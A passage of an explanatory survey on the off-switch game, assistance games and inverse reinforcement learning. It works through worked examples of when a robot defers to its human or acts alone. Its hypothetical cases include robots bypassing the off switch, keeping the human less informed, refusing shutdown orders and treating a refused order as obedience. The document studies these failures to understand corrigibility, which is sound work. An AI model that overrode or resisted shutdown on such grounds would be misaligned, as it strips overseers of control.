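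R defers less here, but it isn't acting against H's interest, since the payoff is hers and she gets 1.75 instead of 1. Garber and his co-authors add that a payoff function may not express everything H prefers. If so, they would still worry about an R that avoids shutdown to maximise it.

### Giving either side more information

The paper's clearest results cover the two cases in which one player's observation is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing about the state to what the other player already sees. If R's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which R always defers, even if H doesn't know the whole state. The original game is an example of this case. If H's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which R never defers, because R can already see everything H can, including what H wants, and so never needs to ask.

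Between the extremes, more information never lowers the expected payoff as long as both players play optimally. Here, one set-up is more informative than another if adding noise to each player's observation separately, perhaps guided by a shared random draw, turns the first into the second. The noise must be added separately because combining the players' observations can raise the payoff even when some information is lost. For example, suppose the state is a random pair of numbers, each 1 or 2, and acting pays 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If H and R see one number each, their best expected payoff is 0.75. If H learns only whether the numbers differ and R sees nothing, it is 1. The second set-up contains less information in total, but H has all of it and can use it.

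The payoff may rise while R defers less. Garber and his co-authors show this with a variant of the file example that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If H sees only the first digit of the version number, she stops the code on 1.0 and 1.1 and allows it on 2.0. R defers with both types, and the expected payoff is 1. If H sees the whole number, she also allows the code on 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average. That is right for type B but wrong for type A, so R's incentive to defer with type A falls from +1/3 to −1/3, and it runs type A code without asking. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, even though R consults H less.

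Taking information away from R can also backfire. In another example from the longer version of the paper by Garber and colleagues, R offers to fix all the bugs in H's code, which risks adding new ones. Its help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. R sees the number of bugs, and H knows how skilled she is. If there are many bugs, help benefits both novices and experts, so R acts without asking. Otherwise it defers, and the expected payoff is 11/6. If a designer prevents R from telling "some" from "many", R acts without asking in both cases, so it defers less often and the expected payoff falls to 5/3.

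Both examples have the same cause. What the players can see determines which combinations of cases they can single out for action. When their information changes, so does the best available combination, which may require more or less asking. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they arise in practice.

### Letting the two communicate

Garber and his co-authors then let each player send the other one free message before R chooses. Adding possible messages never lowers the expected payoff in optimal play. If R has at least as many messages as possible observations, it can tell H everything it observes, and there is an optimal pair of policies in which R always defers. In the first file example, two messages are enough. R reports the type of code, H runs the code only in the two good cases, and the expected payoff rises to 2.

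If H, rather than R, can report everything, there is an optimal pair in which R never defers. The payoff in the file example is again 2, so H does equally well either way, but R gives her a chance to veto only in the first arrangement.

When R has too few messages to report everything, an extra one can reduce deference. The longer paper constructs a game in which R has three possible observations, two of them rare and with high stakes. If R can't send any information, it always defers. If it has two messages, it uses one for each rare observation, so that H knows exactly which one R has. To ask about the common observation as well, R would have to reuse a message and blur its meaning, so it acts without asking instead. The rare observations can be as rare as we like, so R can go from always deferring to almost never deferring. A third message makes it always defer again. (With the paper's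 own payoffs, reusing a message turns out to be exactly as good, so R could also go on deferring. Raising the smaller of the two gains under the common observation by half breaks the tie and secures the result.)

Another example shows that R may also defer less when H loses the ability to send messages. If she can send one of two messages, R defers 40 per cent of the time and acts without asking 20 per cent of the time. If she can't, R defers only 20 per cent of the time, but it switches itself off the rest of the time and never acts without asking. The theorems cover only how often R waits for H, so less deference can mean either that R bypasses the switch, which reduces H's control, or that it has already turned itself off.

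All this requires H to work out what R's question implies about R's observation, and many people wouldn't. Finding an optimal pair is also NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The paper therefore considers an H who uses only her own observation and ignores the fact that R asked. R still bypasses her in the file example, and the results about giving either side more information still hold for deference.

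But giving this H more information can make her worse off. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and R sees A or B with equal probability. The action is worth 1 in the first state and −4 in the third. In the second, it is worth 2 if R sees A and −3 if R sees B. If H can tell all three states apart, she allows the action only in the first, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can recognise only the third, she allows the action in the other two. R then defers when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the expected payoff is 1/2. R would therefore have a reason to keep her less informed. Doing so would raise her expected payoff but weaken her ability to judge what R does, which is hard to reconcile with the broader idea of corrigibility.

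### When learning is worth having

In Garber's game, R trusts its own reasoning and H's. Neth questions both, first by examining the conditions of I. J. Good's classic 1967 theorem, which underlies Theorem 1.

Suppose R will learn exactly one of several possible pieces of evidence, E, each with probability p(E), and then choose an action f. If it chooses after learning, its expected utility is the left-hand side below, and if it chooses now, it is the right-hand side:

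Σ p(E) · max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

R can always ignore what it learns. The action that looks best now is still available after every E, so the best choice after each E is at least as good, and so is the average. The proof assumes that:

- R maximises expected utility and is certain that it will still do so after learning.
- R is certain that it will update by conditionalization, so that its new probability for any claim A is p(A and E)/p(E).
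- Learning is free and leaves R's options and utilities unchanged.
- The actions don't affect which state is true.

Neth drops the first two conditions in turn. He sets the third aside, but notes that a proposal might change what H wants, which could give R an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

Some decision theories reject expected utility. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p². Neth gives no figures for this case, so the figures here are for the box of papers. Suppose R is 99 per cent sure that the papers are clutter, H is right 96 per cent of the time, and R is free to decide after hearing her answer.

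- If R acts without asking, the value is −20 + 0.99² × 30 = 9.40.
- If R asks and H says no, its confidence falls to about 80 per cent. Throwing out the box is then worth −0.57, so R leaves it.
- Asking therefore has a 0.04 per cent chance of −20, a 4.92 per cent chance of zero and a 95.04 per cent chance of +10. This is worth 9.02.

So R acts without asking. An R that maximised expected utility would lose nothing by asking, because if H said no, it would still value throwing out the box at about 4 and would overrule her. The cautious R avoids asking because it would obey a no. This makes R defer less, but it doesn't leave H worse off in ordinary expected utility, which is 9.7 if R acts and 9.5 if it asks and follows her answer.

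Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that avoiding evidence can be epistemically commendable if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational. Agents that use a range of probabilities instead of a single one can also prefer not to learn. Neth responds to the suggestion that designers should not build such agents by saying that many people are sensitive to risk and may want machines that share their attitude.

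Risk aversion can overturn Theorem 1 only if H's answer might be wrong. Deferring to a faultless H is never worse than the alternatives, whatever U turns out to be, so even a cautious agent has no reason to refuse.

### A robot that may misuse the answer

R might also doubt that it will update correctly on H's answer. Suppose H is faultless, but R thinks there is a probability d that it will read her yes as a no, or her no as a yes. If R is 99 per cent sure about the papers, asking is worth 9.9(1 − d) − 0.2d, or 9.9 − 10.1d. Acting without asking is worth 9.7, so R does that once d exceeds about 2 per cent.

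*Rational Aversion to Information*, by Neth, argues more generally that rationality can require an agent unsure of its own updating to refuse free and relevant information. Neth's off-switch paper gives two reasons to expect machines to have this doubt. Exact conditionalization is NP-hard in standard models, so real systems will at best approximate it. Any physical system can also malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced agent will presumably realise that this includes itself.

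If R's doubt is justified, acting is better for H on average than asking her and then updating badly, so R isn't working against her. But the problem arises only if R makes the final decision. In the original game, H's answer takes effect automatically, so R has nothing to update and H would get 9.9, the best result available. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that his two objections depend on the version of the game. R's aversion to learning matters when R may still choose after hearing H, while misleading answers matter when her answer binds R. A switch that physically cuts the power therefore avoids the problem of R's aversion to learning, provided that R leaves it connected.

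### Answers that misreport what the human wants

In Neth's remaining objection, R updates perfectly and maximises ordinary expected utility, but H's answer might not reflect her preferences. His example, adapted from Russell, is a robot considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. R believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to H, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. There is a 90 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average. If H's answer always reflects her preferences, deferring to her therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

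Now let her answer be misleading with probability ε. Deferring is worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

R books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for an H who errs at random, but H's answer can mislead for many reasons. R may mishear her, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. A designer could try to make R ignore these possibilities, but Neth thinks an R this naive about people would be bad at many of the jobs we might want it for.

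The example also shows that learning H's answer is different from deferring to it. At an ε of 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.7. If R could hear H's answer and then decide for itself, it would get 40, because it would book even after a no. Good's theorem still holds, since R is willing to hear the answer but not to be bound by it.

The threshold is so low because R was already nearly sure. In Russell's original version, the booking is worth between −40 and 60, acting is worth 10, and deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, so R defers when ε is below 31 per cent. Neth's argument therefore refutes the claim that R always defers, but it does not establish how often R will fail to defer. He responds that a single failure could be irreversible, for example if a robot stopped climate change by a method that permanently turned the sky orange. He adds that misleading signals are too common to assume such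 failures are rare.

Whether R harms H depends on its prior, the belief it starts with. If the prior is reasonable, booking without asking is better for H on average, so R defers less without harming her. If the prior is wrong, R can act strongly against her interest. Suppose the hotel is really worth between −90 and 10 to people like H, while R still believes it is worth between −10 and 90, and ε is 2 per cent. R books without asking, and H loses 40 on average, whereas she would have lost only 0.3 if R had deferred.

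If H were faultless, this mistake in R's prior would have been harmless, because R would have deferred anyway. But when H's answers can mislead R, designers have to get the prior right, and Neth suspects that this is just as hard as specifying H's utility function correctly.

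## Learning from orders and the cost of obedience

If R kept working for H, a few cancelled bookings would teach it that she dislikes expensive hotels, and a prior as wrong as that one would not last. The off-switch game doesn't include this kind of learning, because R makes a single decision with a fixed belief about U. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaces that decision with a long series of orders, from which R learns what H wants. As it learns, R also gets better at recognising orders that H shouldn't have given. The paper works out how much H gains if R refuses those orders, and how much obedience she gives up in return.

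### An order that R may refuse

The model is a supervision POMDP. At each step, H orders an action, R observes the order and the state of the world, and R then chooses which action to carry out. As in an assistance game, H and R share a reward function, but only H knows its parameter θ.

The reward is a weighted sum, θ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of numbers, or features, that describe action a in state s, and θ is the list of weights H puts on them. If R is clearing out boxes, the features might be the shelf space it frees and the number of letters it loses.

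A rational H always orders the best action. A noisily rational H orders an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the expected total reward if R takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. This extends the earlier formula, which covered H's choice to allow or stop one action, to a choice among any number of actions.

Milli and colleagues compare two kinds of robot. A blindly obedient robot carries out H's latest order. An IRL robot treats that order as further evidence about what she wants. It estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best according to that estimate.

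To keep the analysis simple, the paper mostly studies a repeated game, in which the next state doesn't depend on the current state or on what R does. R can then treat each round separately, since nothing it does now affects its later options or what it will learn. Two quantities describe how R behaves in a given round:

- Obedience is the probability that R carries out H's order.
- The autonomy advantage is the expected reward from R's action minus the expected reward from the action H ordered.

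When R obeys, the two rewards are equal, so R can only gain an advantage by sometimes refusing.

Deferring in the off-switch game handed the decision to H, whereas here her order informs R without binding it.

### Three theorems about refusing

Theorem 1 shows that the optimal robot is the IRL robot that uses the posterior mean, which is the average value of θ given the prior and all the orders so far. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward depends only on the average weights, so R can ignore the rest of its belief without losing expected reward. This robot's autonomy advantage is at least zero in every round, for the same reason as in Good's theorem about free information. R could always obey, so it refuses only when it expects to do better.

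According to Theorem 3, this robot is blindly obedient if and only if H is rational. If H never errs, R can rule out every θ under which one of her orders would have been a mistake. Her latest order is then the best action under every remaining θ, and so also under their average. If H errs, R eventually learns θ well enough to recognise some of her mistaken orders and refuse them.

Theorem 2 covers any IRL robot whose estimate converges to the true θ, not just the optimal one. As the estimate converges, the robot's obedience approaches the probability that H's order is optimal, and its autonomy advantage approaches everything H's errors would have lost her.

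Suppose that every evening H tells R either to leave the workshop heater on or to turn it off. She always wants the same thing, but R doesn't know which, and begins by thinking both equally likely. One order in four is a slip. Doing what she wants is worth +1 and doing the opposite is worth −1, so blind obedience is worth an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per evening. R does best by following the majority of her orders so far, including the latest.

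| Order | Obedience | Autonomy advantage | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0 | none |
| Third | 81% | 0.19 | 25% |
| Ninth | 76% | 0.40 | 8% |
| In the limit | 75% | 0.50 | 0% |

On the third evening, R refuses if the first two orders agreed with each other and the third contradicts them. A quarter of these refusals go against what H wants, but refusing is still better on average because the other three quarters protect her from a mistaken order. "Never negative" in Theorem 1 therefore describes an average over R's own prior and its own model of how H errs, both of which have to be right.

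Theorem 3 has one exception. If H's orders are completely random, R learns nothing from them, however many it receives. If R also starts with no opinion about the heater, it has no reason to prefer another action to the one H ordered, so blind obedience is as good as any other policy even though H is not at all rational.

### Why a worse supervisor makes R look better

Milli and colleagues also simulated the repeated game. In each run, they drew the ten weights in θ from a standard normal distribution, and in each round they drew ten features for each of ten actions from the same distribution. H was noisily rational with β = 2. With weights of a typical size, the values of the actions have a standard deviation of about 3.2. If two actions differ in value by that much, H is about five times as likely to order the better one.

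R estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that made H's orders most probable. As the theorems predict, R's autonomy advantage was positive and rose to its maximum, while its obedience fell until it followed only H's optimal orders. When the simulated H was noisier, the advantage took longer to reach its maximum, but that maximum was larger.

To see why in the heater example, suppose H gives the wrong order 40 per cent of the time instead of 25. Obeying her is now worth only 0.2 per evening, so a robot that knows what she wants gains 0.8 by not obeying blindly, instead of 0.5. But each order is weaker evidence of what she wants. A robot that has to learn this from her orders gains about 0.10 on the third evening instead of 0.19, and 0.27 on the ninth instead of 0.40.

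Autonomy advantage compares R with H's own orders, so it goes up when her orders get worse. The larger gain therefore does not mean that H is better off with R. On the ninth evening, the R with the careless supervisor earns 0.47 and the R with the more careful one earns 0.90.

### Orders that R can never follow

Some orders make no sense to an IRL robot, whatever it has learned. Lemma 1 states that R will carry out an order only if some possible θ makes that order optimal. The paper calls such orders undominated, and gives an example of one that fails the test. There are three actions with two features each:

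| Action | Features | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (−1, −1) | −(θ₁ + θ₂) |
| a₂ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₃ | (1, 1) | θ₁ + θ₂ |

The best action is a₃ if θ₁ + θ₂ is positive and a₁ if it is negative. The middle action, a₂, is never better than both, and it ties with them only when the sum is zero. So if H orders a₂, R concludes that she has made a mistake and does something else.

Suppose the three actions are turning the heater down, leaving it alone and turning it up. An R that assumes H's comfort rises or falls linearly with temperature can't represent a preference for the room as it is. Even if H ordered it every evening for a year to leave the heater alone, it would not comply.

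In the example, R can never follow the order whose features are all zero, which is a natural way to represent doing nothing or being switched off. If R can always move each feature in either direction, it will treat "off" as the wrong order under every θ. This could not happen in the simulations as long as R had the right features. Ten random points in ten dimensions are all corners of the shape they form, so every order is best under some θ.

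When an order is undominated, whether R follows it depends on how R estimates θ. Theorem 4 compares three estimates after the first order from a noisily rational H. The maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior. The maximum-a-posteriori (MAP) robot picks the single most probable θ after combining the prior with the order, and the posterior-mean robot averages all possible values of θ, weighted by their posterior probability.

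The maximum-likelihood robot follows every undominated first order, so if any IRL robot would obey the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. The estimate needs a limit on the size of θ. Without one, larger weights always make the order slightly more probable, so there is no most likely value.

This guarantee does not hold for the other two robots. Milli and colleagues leave out their counterexamples for lack of space, but the heater example provides some. Suppose R starts out 95 per cent sure that H wants the heater off. H's orders are right three times in four, and her first is to leave it on. After that order, R is still 86 per cent sure that she wants it off, so the MAP robot and the posterior-mean robot both turn it off, while the maximum-likelihood robot leaves it on.

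The MAP robot may also refuse an order that the optimal robot would obey. Suppose leaving the heater on rather than off is worth −1 to H with probability 0.6 and +5 with probability 0.4, and that β is 10, so her orders are not much better than guesses. She orders R to leave it on. After the order, −1 is still the most probable value, at 53 per cent, so the MAP robot turns the heater off. The average value is +1.8, so the posterior-mean robot leaves it on.

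Milli and colleagues recommend the maximum-likelihood estimate partly because it leads R to defer to H while R has little evidence about her. It also has advantages when R is wrong about β. But the theorem offers limited protection for an off switch because it covers only H's first order, and an order to shut down would normally come after many others, when R is confident in its model of her.

### When a wrong refusal is irreversible

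In the supervision POMDP, shutting down is an action like any other. Once R has learned θ, it obeys an order to shut down only if shutting down is best for H. H has little reason to object if R is right, and in the repeated game she loses little even if R is wrong, because the next round starts afresh and she can give the order again. Outside that game, though, a robot that wrongly refuses to shut down may do damage that she can't reverse, or make sure that her next order has no effect.

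In the heater example, H might want the heater off because its wiring is faulty. If R uses the majority rule and follows the latest order in a tie, the chance that it ever refuses a correct order is exactly 1 in 9. This happens if her slips at some point outnumber her correct orders by two, which has a probability of (1/3)². R's average reward per evening still approaches the maximum. By that measure, R would have a nearly perfect record even if a single wrong refusal would burn the workshop down, which would give it an 11 per cent chance of causing a fire.

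This doesn't show that maximising expected reward is a mistake. R used the majority rule because the two kinds of error were equally bad, and they no longer are. If a wrong refusal is 1,000 times worse than wrongly turning the heater off, R should refuse an order to turn it off only when the odds that H wants it on are better than 1,000 to 1. Each order changes the odds by a factor of three, so before the order it refuses, R would need to have heard at least eight more orders for "on" than for "off". If H wants the heater off, the chance that R ever refuses to turn it off is (1/3)⁸, or 1 in 6,561.

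But that figure assumes her slips are independent and that R knows how common they are. If one misunderstanding led H to give the wrong order eight evenings in a row, R would be just as confident, with far less reason. R needs more evidence to refuse an order when the stakes are high, but it still judges that evidence by its own model of H.

A different problem with guarantees about average reward is that they assume the agent can recover from every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning theory requires only that an agent's average regret per round, meaning its shortfall from a benchmark, approach zero. The agent can meet that standard while making any number of mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that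 round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a high average payoff, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

The total regret matters here, not the choice between adding and multiplying. Plaut and colleagues prove that their method also works for sums. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), interprets the additive version as the total irreversible damage.

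The agent in this model can ask a mentor what to do, and the mentor's answer decides what the agent does in that round. In the worst case, an agent that asks at a rate approaching zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, an agent can bring both its total regret and its rate of asking towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

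Regret in this model is measured against the mentor, whereas Milli and colleagues measure how far R can improve on H. An agent that only has to be about as safe as its mentor does not need to overrule anyone, so it does not need an autonomy advantage. Matching the mentor's safety seems the better aim for shutdown, where the benefit of correcting H's occasional mistakes is small compared with the harm from one wrong refusal. But this aim requires a mentor whose own decisions are safe.

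Most results on repeated assistance games still measure the average shortfall per round, not the total. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human who sees the state of the world and an assistant who sees only what the human does. It gives efficient learning methods for both players and measures their shortfall against 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best joint policy's reward. Guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total shortfall after T rounds is at most T^(3/4), which is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and a million after 100 million. Between those two points, the bound on the average shortfall drops from 0.1 to 0.01, while the bound on the total grows a thousandfold.

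### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a human player builds a house in Minecraft, a computer game about placing and breaking blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both receive +1 each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 for each mistake.

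Standard reinforcement learning failed at this because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next action, and uses the predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. With a simulated human, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house, and the human's building actions fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper only reduced them to 241.

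Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of five. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. AssistanceZero's response to correction impressed participants. When they broke one or two blocks of something it had built wrongly, it broke the rest.

The assistant treats a correction as evidence about the whole plan, as an IRL robot should. The study doesn't test obedience, though. Each player can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so the human can't give an order or switch the assistant off. The study also didn't measure how often the assistant persisted against a player's wishes.

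While trying to get standard reinforcement learning to work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed, which helped slightly. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The usual argument that an assistant has no reason to obstruct H depends on the two sharing a reward, and this small change to make training easier removed the shared reward.

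Later work applies assistance games to language models. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replace the fixed set of goals with goals that users express in ordinary language and may change during a conversation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present REVOIR, an assistant that decides whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask about it first. It lists several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would answer a question in each case, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time.

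In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of them. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, the researchers varied whether the assistant's answer was final or the user could correct it. When correction was possible, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. So it consults the user beforehand mainly when the user cannot correct a mistake later, as the argument about irreversible refusals requires. But the users were language models, and they ended a conversation by accepting an answer, so no user had to stop an assistant that preferred to continue.

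The closest thing to a test of overriding is a small block-building game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026). H and R are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. R infers the shape from H's move, assuming she plays as if she were alone.

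Suppose H wants shape A and places her block at the side. Someone building A alone would always do this, and someone building B alone would do it half the time, so her move only doubles the odds of A. If R began more than two-thirds sure of B, it still thinks B is more likely and puts its block on top. If she had placed hers on top, R would have completed B at the side. She has made no error, but she cannot stop R from building the wrong shape.

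Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this with a robot that treats H's move as a deliberate signal. If H puts her block at the side, the robot infers that she wants A, because she would have put it on top to avoid confusion if she wanted B. The robot builds whichever shape H signals, no matter how sure it was beforehand that she wanted the other one, and is corrigible in that limited sense.

The fix works best if H really is signalling. Suppose she wants B nine times in ten and R knows this. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1. If H signals, the new robot earns the maximum of 2. If she builds as though she were alone, the new robot mistakes half of her attempts at B for A and earns 1.1 on average, while the robot she couldn't correct earns 1.8.

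## Wrong assumptions about the human and attempts to detect them

A robot that infers H's wishes from her behaviour has to assume something about how she chooses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that her moves are deliberate signals, which may be false. Milli and colleagues examine two more basic mistakes, in which R is wrong about how often H errs or about what she cares about. The first makes no difference to some robots, but the second can leave H worse off than if R had obeyed her.

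### A wrong noise level

In the repeated game, a noisily rational H orders action a with a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(a)/β). The weights θ and the noise β appear only as the ratio θ/β, so R can't tell from her orders whether both are small or both are large. A maximum-likelihood R finds the ratio that best fits her orders and multiplies it by the β it assumes. If the assumed β is twice the true β, all the estimated weights double. The estimated value of every action then doubles too, which doesn't change which action is best, so R does exactly what it would have done with the right β. This is the first half of Theorem 5.

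According to the second half, the optimal robot, which uses the posterior mean, has no such protection. It combines H's orders with a prior, and β determines how much each order counts against that prior. Suppose again that R starts out 95 per cent sure that H wants the workshop heater off, and that a quarter of her orders are slips. If R has the slip rate right, it leaves the heater on once orders for "on" outnumber orders for "off" by three. If R believes that 40 per cent of her orders are slips, it needs a lead of eight, and if it believes that 10 per cent are, it needs a lead of two. The maximum-likelihood robot follows the majority of her orders in all three cases.

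The rescaling argument can fail because Theorem 4 needed a cap on the size of θ, which the rescaled weights may exceed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same argument to experts who are more or less random than the learner assumes, provided the rescaled weights still fit under the cap. The size of the weights also matters if R compares them with something in fixed units, such as a penalty for interrupting H. An R that overestimated β would then overestimate the stakes of every decision and ask H more often.

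More seriously, the theorem covers only the amount of noise, and H may err in other ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she can't see another one further off. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the far reward can't be much better than the near one. In simulations with several kinds of irrationality, this wrong assumption damaged R's inferences far more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes even improved them when R knew about it.

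*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) confirms that a wrong β is harmless for noisily rational humans in general. But it also proves that a wide class of human models are not robust to even the smallest error about how heavily H discounts later rewards, or about how the world responds to her actions. Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour at one discount rate and to different behaviour at another, so if R assumes the wrong rate, it may infer a reward function far from hers.

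### Missing and extra features

In Milli and colleagues' other experiment, R saw either only some of the features H cared about or all of them plus some irrelevant ones. It estimated a weight for each feature it saw.

When R's list of features included irrelevant ones, R was more obedient than it would have been with the right list. It still had a positive autonomy advantage (the reward it gains over obeying every order), which eventually reached the maximum because R learned to give the irrelevant features no weight. When the list was missing features, R was less obedient than it should have been. Its advantage could then be negative, meaning H would have been better off with a robot that obeyed every order.

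This happens in a version of the heater example where H never slips. She wants the heater on except when electricity is expensive, which happens at random on one evening in four. If the price isn't among R's features, R receives the same mixture of orders as before. It concludes that she wants the heater on and refuses the other orders as slips. Every refusal is now a mistake, and R does 0.5 per evening worse than blind obedience instead of 0.5 better.

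Suppose instead that R tracks the price and H doesn't care about it. When H orders "off" by mistake on an expensive evening, R is more likely to obey because the price could explain the order. After enough evenings, R learns that the price doesn't matter to her and starts refusing her mistaken orders.

Missing features also make some orders impossible for R to follow, because R carries out an order only if some θ makes the ordered action the best. If R describes ten actions by a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so R will never carry out orders to take the other eight. With two features, and values drawn as in the simulations, an average of between five and six of the ten actions can be best.

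Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. This is good advice, but a designer can add only the features she thinks of. Carey adds in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot uncertain about everything that could matter would have far too much to compute.

### A trial period

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for R to find out that features are missing:

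1. R obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds, ten in the experiment.
2. For each of those rounds, R estimates θ from that round's order alone, as if it were the first order it had ever received. It then checks whether the action it would choose is the one H ordered.
3. R calculates the share of rounds in which the two agree.
4. If the share isn't close to one, R continues to obey every order. If it is, R starts acting on its own estimate of θ, using all the orders so far.

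The check depends on Theorem 4, which showed that a maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that is best under some θ. If R would have refused an order, no weights on its features can make sense of that order. A low share of agreement therefore suggests that the features are wrong, provided such orders would be rare with the right ones. (Milli and colleagues write that "undominated" orders should be rare, but those are the orders R can follow. The argument needs dominated orders to be rare.)

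In the simulations, a robot with missing features did better with the test than without it, and a robot with the right features did equally well either way.

The test is good at catching large gaps but much worse at catching small ones. If R couldn't make sense of half of H's orders, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten rounds without a disagreement. But when nine features describe ten actions, each action can be best under some θ (barring coincidences), so an R that lacks one of H's ten features passes every time. Such an R might still be more useful on average than an obedient one, since it knows about most of what H wants. However, the test gives no warning if the missing feature is the reason she would order a shutdown.

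The R that doesn't know about electricity prices also passes. It has only two actions, and each is best under some θ, so any single order makes sense. Her orders conflict only when R considers several together, and those conflicts look just like the mistakes it expects her to make.

### A robot that predicts H perfectly

Carey gives a counterexample in which R acts wrongly after passing the trial with a perfect score. In each round, H chooses between a better action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻, and then the game returns to its starting point. R's model treats the two as a single action, a, and whenever R decides on a, it performs a⁻. H orders a⁺ every time. R registers this as an order for a, as it predicted, so it finds nothing wrong with its model. After the trial, R performs a⁻ in every round, and there is no limit to how much H can lose.

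Now suppose that a⁺ is shutting down and a⁻ is carrying on. H orders R to shut down, R carries on, and R counts this as obedience. R gets no evidence that anything is wrong, however often she repeats the order. Extra features wouldn't help either, because the error is in R's list of actions.

The example assumes that R carries out H's orders correctly during the trial, when it obeys blindly. If R also confused the two actions during the trial, H might notice that her orders had no effect, but R still wouldn't. In that case even a blindly obedient robot would fail to shut down.

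### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Carey's R predicts H perfectly and is still wrong about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this can happen to any robot that learns only from behaviour. Even if R knows exactly what H would do in every situation, it can infer her preferences only by splitting her behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes any biases. They prove that every reward function fits her behaviour if R pairs it with a suitable planner.

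Four different accounts of H's preferences and rationality predict the same orders when she orders the heater turned on three evenings in four. She may want it on and sometimes make a mistake. She may be perfectly rational and want exactly what she orders each evening. She may have no preferences and give these orders anyway. Or she may be perfectly irrational and want the opposite of what she orders.

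Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and they find that preferring simpler accounts makes matters worse. The last three accounts of H are among the simplest possible, because they add almost nothing to a bare description of what she does. A realistic account is more complex because it has to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Whatever account R prefers, it can reverse both the reward function and the planner to get another that is about equally simple and fits equally well, so R can't use simplicity to work out whether H wants something or its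 opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true account was the shortest. But the basic problem doesn't depend on how R measures simplicity. R needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and it can't get these from behaviour alone. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. Without normative assumptions, whatever R does, some reward function that fits H's behaviour makes R's shortfall at least half the worst possible.

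R can get outside information from tasks in which it already knows what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes that R use such tasks to learn how behaviour relates to reward, without assuming a particular model of human error. This would help if people made the same kinds of mistakes in new tasks, but they may change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human errors assumes that people always choose in the same way.

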